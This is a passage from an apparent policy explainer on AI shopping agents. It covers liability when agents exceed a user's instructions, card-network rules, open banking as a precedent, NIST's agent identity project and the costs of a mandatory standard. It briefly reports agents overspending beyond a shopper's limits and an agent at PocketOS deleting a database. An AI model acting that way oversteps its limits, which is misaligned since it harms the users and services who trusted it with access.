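The bank would also need to see the mandate before it took on the loss. It may now know what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a report from a US banking conference in November. The shopper's grounds for a dispute also depend on whether she used a credit or debit card. US credit card rules let her contest goods that did not arrive as agreed, as well as payments she never authorized. Debit card rules mainly cover errors and unauthorized payments, and they generally exclude a payment by someone to whom she gave the card or login. How that exclusion applies to software is unclear. If a court treated the agent like a friend who had borrowed the card, she might have no claim against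 her bank for a 300-euro ticket.

A New York enforcement attorney quoted by PYMNTS argued instead that AI providers should pay when their software exceeds its instructions. This would give the agent platform a strong reason to keep to Dana's limits, but rail.example would have less reason to check them, because someone else would also be paying for its mistakes. The platform might then have to pay shops to check, or send its agents only to shops that do. A rule that split the loss according to which side had skipped its check would be closer to the chip rule.

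So far the card networks have released products and proposals, but they do not appear to have adopted such a rule for agents. *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reports that Visa and Mastercard have tools for managing agent risk and are working with the payments company Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol. *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes how the networks are also shaping the rules through payments between businesses. Companies already set spending rules for their staff, so business payments may be an easier place to begin than Dana's weekend trip.

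The chip rule worked partly because the card networks chose the same date and the same technology. By contrast, *Cards Make Their Case in an Agentic World* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes Visa, Mastercard, American Express and Capital One as racing each other to build payment systems for agents. There may also be little pressure to agree on a shared standard yet. Many consumers still hesitate to let an agent spend their money, according to *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026), and disputes over agents' purchases will cost little as long as agents make few of them.

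Liability rules of this kind also cover only payments. When the agent at PocketOS deleted a database, there was no card network to decide whether the customer or Railway should pay. A contract between the two or a court could settle that, but neither would apply to every service at once.

### Making it the law

Before open banking, budgeting apps often asked customers for their bank passwords and logged in as them to retrieve their transactions. Banks disliked this access and could not distinguish the apps from the customers. Other services now face the same problem with agents that use Dana's login.

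Britain's competition authority ended the standoff in 2017 by ordering the nine largest banks to build one common interface and pay for the organisation that designed it. The interface went live in January 2018. It builds on OAuth, so apps no longer need the customer's password. A central directory lists the apps that a regulator has authorised, much like the trust registry that agents lack.

Growth was slow at first, taking two years to reach a million users and another four and a half to pass 10 million. The European Union imposed a similar duty on banks through its second Payment Services Directive, but did not prescribe a single interface. Several regional designs appeared, and apps often paid an intermediary to connect to them all. A legal duty can therefore get services to provide access without producing a common standard.

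Of the four levers, only law reliably works on a service that does not want agents at all. The British order was also unusually narrow. It covered nine banks that offered much the same accounts, and customers could do only a few things with those accounts. A general duty to admit agents would cover railways, shops, email providers and hospitals, and someone would have to define the permitted actions for each.

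In the United States, the main government effort is a NIST project that has not yet started building anything. The February 2026 concept paper by Booth and colleagues proposed testing existing standards, including OAuth, MCP and the SPIFFE system for identifying running programs, on agents inside companies. The project plans to produce a voluntary practice guide for companies, with example systems built in a laboratory from commercial products.

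The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announces a talk on 10 November and still describes the demonstration project as planned. NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) has published a summary of the comments on an online resource hub. Its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (US agencies now call AI "super intelligence", or SI) lists the project's status as "Soliciting Comments", with no fixed deadline for feedback.

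In August, NIST identified some themes in the responses. Companies are giving agents staff passwords, keys that never expire and far more access than a task needs, usually because that is the quickest way to get an agent working. NIST thinks existing standards can handle many cases inside companies. It considers consumers' agents harder, and expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the "secure path" is also the "easy path". *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series on 27 October.

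Other US guidance is further along. In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens from theft and misuse. They cover how government agencies and their cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*). Agencies could make such advice a condition of their contracts, which would affect every company that sells to them. But the government has its own gaps to fill first. *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that agencies have no unified system for establishing an agent's identity.

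No law in the European Union, Britain or the larger Asian economies appears to require a service to verify an agent's delegated authority. Some come close to the subject:

| Place | Measure | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Banks must have customers confirm most online payments, with a code tied to the amount and payee | The shop's own checks, and actions other than payments |
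| European Union | Member states must offer digital identity wallets by the end of 2026 | Wallets prove who Dana is, not what her agent may do |
| Britain | A 2025 act lets ministers extend the open banking model to other industries | It needs further regulations for each industry |
| Singapore | A January 2026 framework for companies that use agents | It is voluntary |

The British act may matter most in the long run. It allows regulations that let an authorised third party act for a customer as well as read her data. For instance, ministers could require energy companies to let a customer's chosen software switch her tariff. Australia passed a similar law in 2024. Neither country designed these powers for AI agents, but the services they cover would face the same problem as rail.example.

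### What a forced standard could cost

Each of these ways of driving adoption can hurt the smallest participants. The Florida shops paid for fraud while they waited for certification. Open banking admits only apps that a regulator has authorised. That is reasonable for access to bank accounts, but a similar rule for agents would exclude a student who writes one at home.

Open agents, which people run on their own computers from freely available code, would be the hardest to bring under a shared standard. They may have no company behind them to apply to a registry, sign a contract with a card network or accept liability for losses. If services had to reject every agent from an unlisted issuer, Dana could use an agent from a large platform but not one she controlled herself. HTTPS has a similar problem on a smaller scale. A public website can easily get a free certificate, but Thompson and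 colleagues note that getting one is still complicated for a device on a home network. An address such as 192.168.0.1 exists on millions of networks, so it has no single owner for a certificate issuer to check. An agent on a laptop often has no public address of its own either.

An approach like Let's Encrypt's could reduce the harm. Let's Encrypt gives a certificate to anyone who can prove control of a domain, without judging who they are. Free keys for agents on the same terms would let a home-made agent identify itself consistently, though rail.example would still want Dana's own approval of a purchase.

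Requiring agents to identify themselves could also harm users. Flanagan mentions people who use an agent because a disability makes websites hard to navigate, and people looking for new work without their current clients' knowledge. If every agent had to identify itself, a site that blocks agents would shut out disabled people who rely on them. Identifiers that stayed the same from site to site could expose the people looking for work. A requirement that applied only when an agent tries to buy, cancel or change something would avoid some of these harms.
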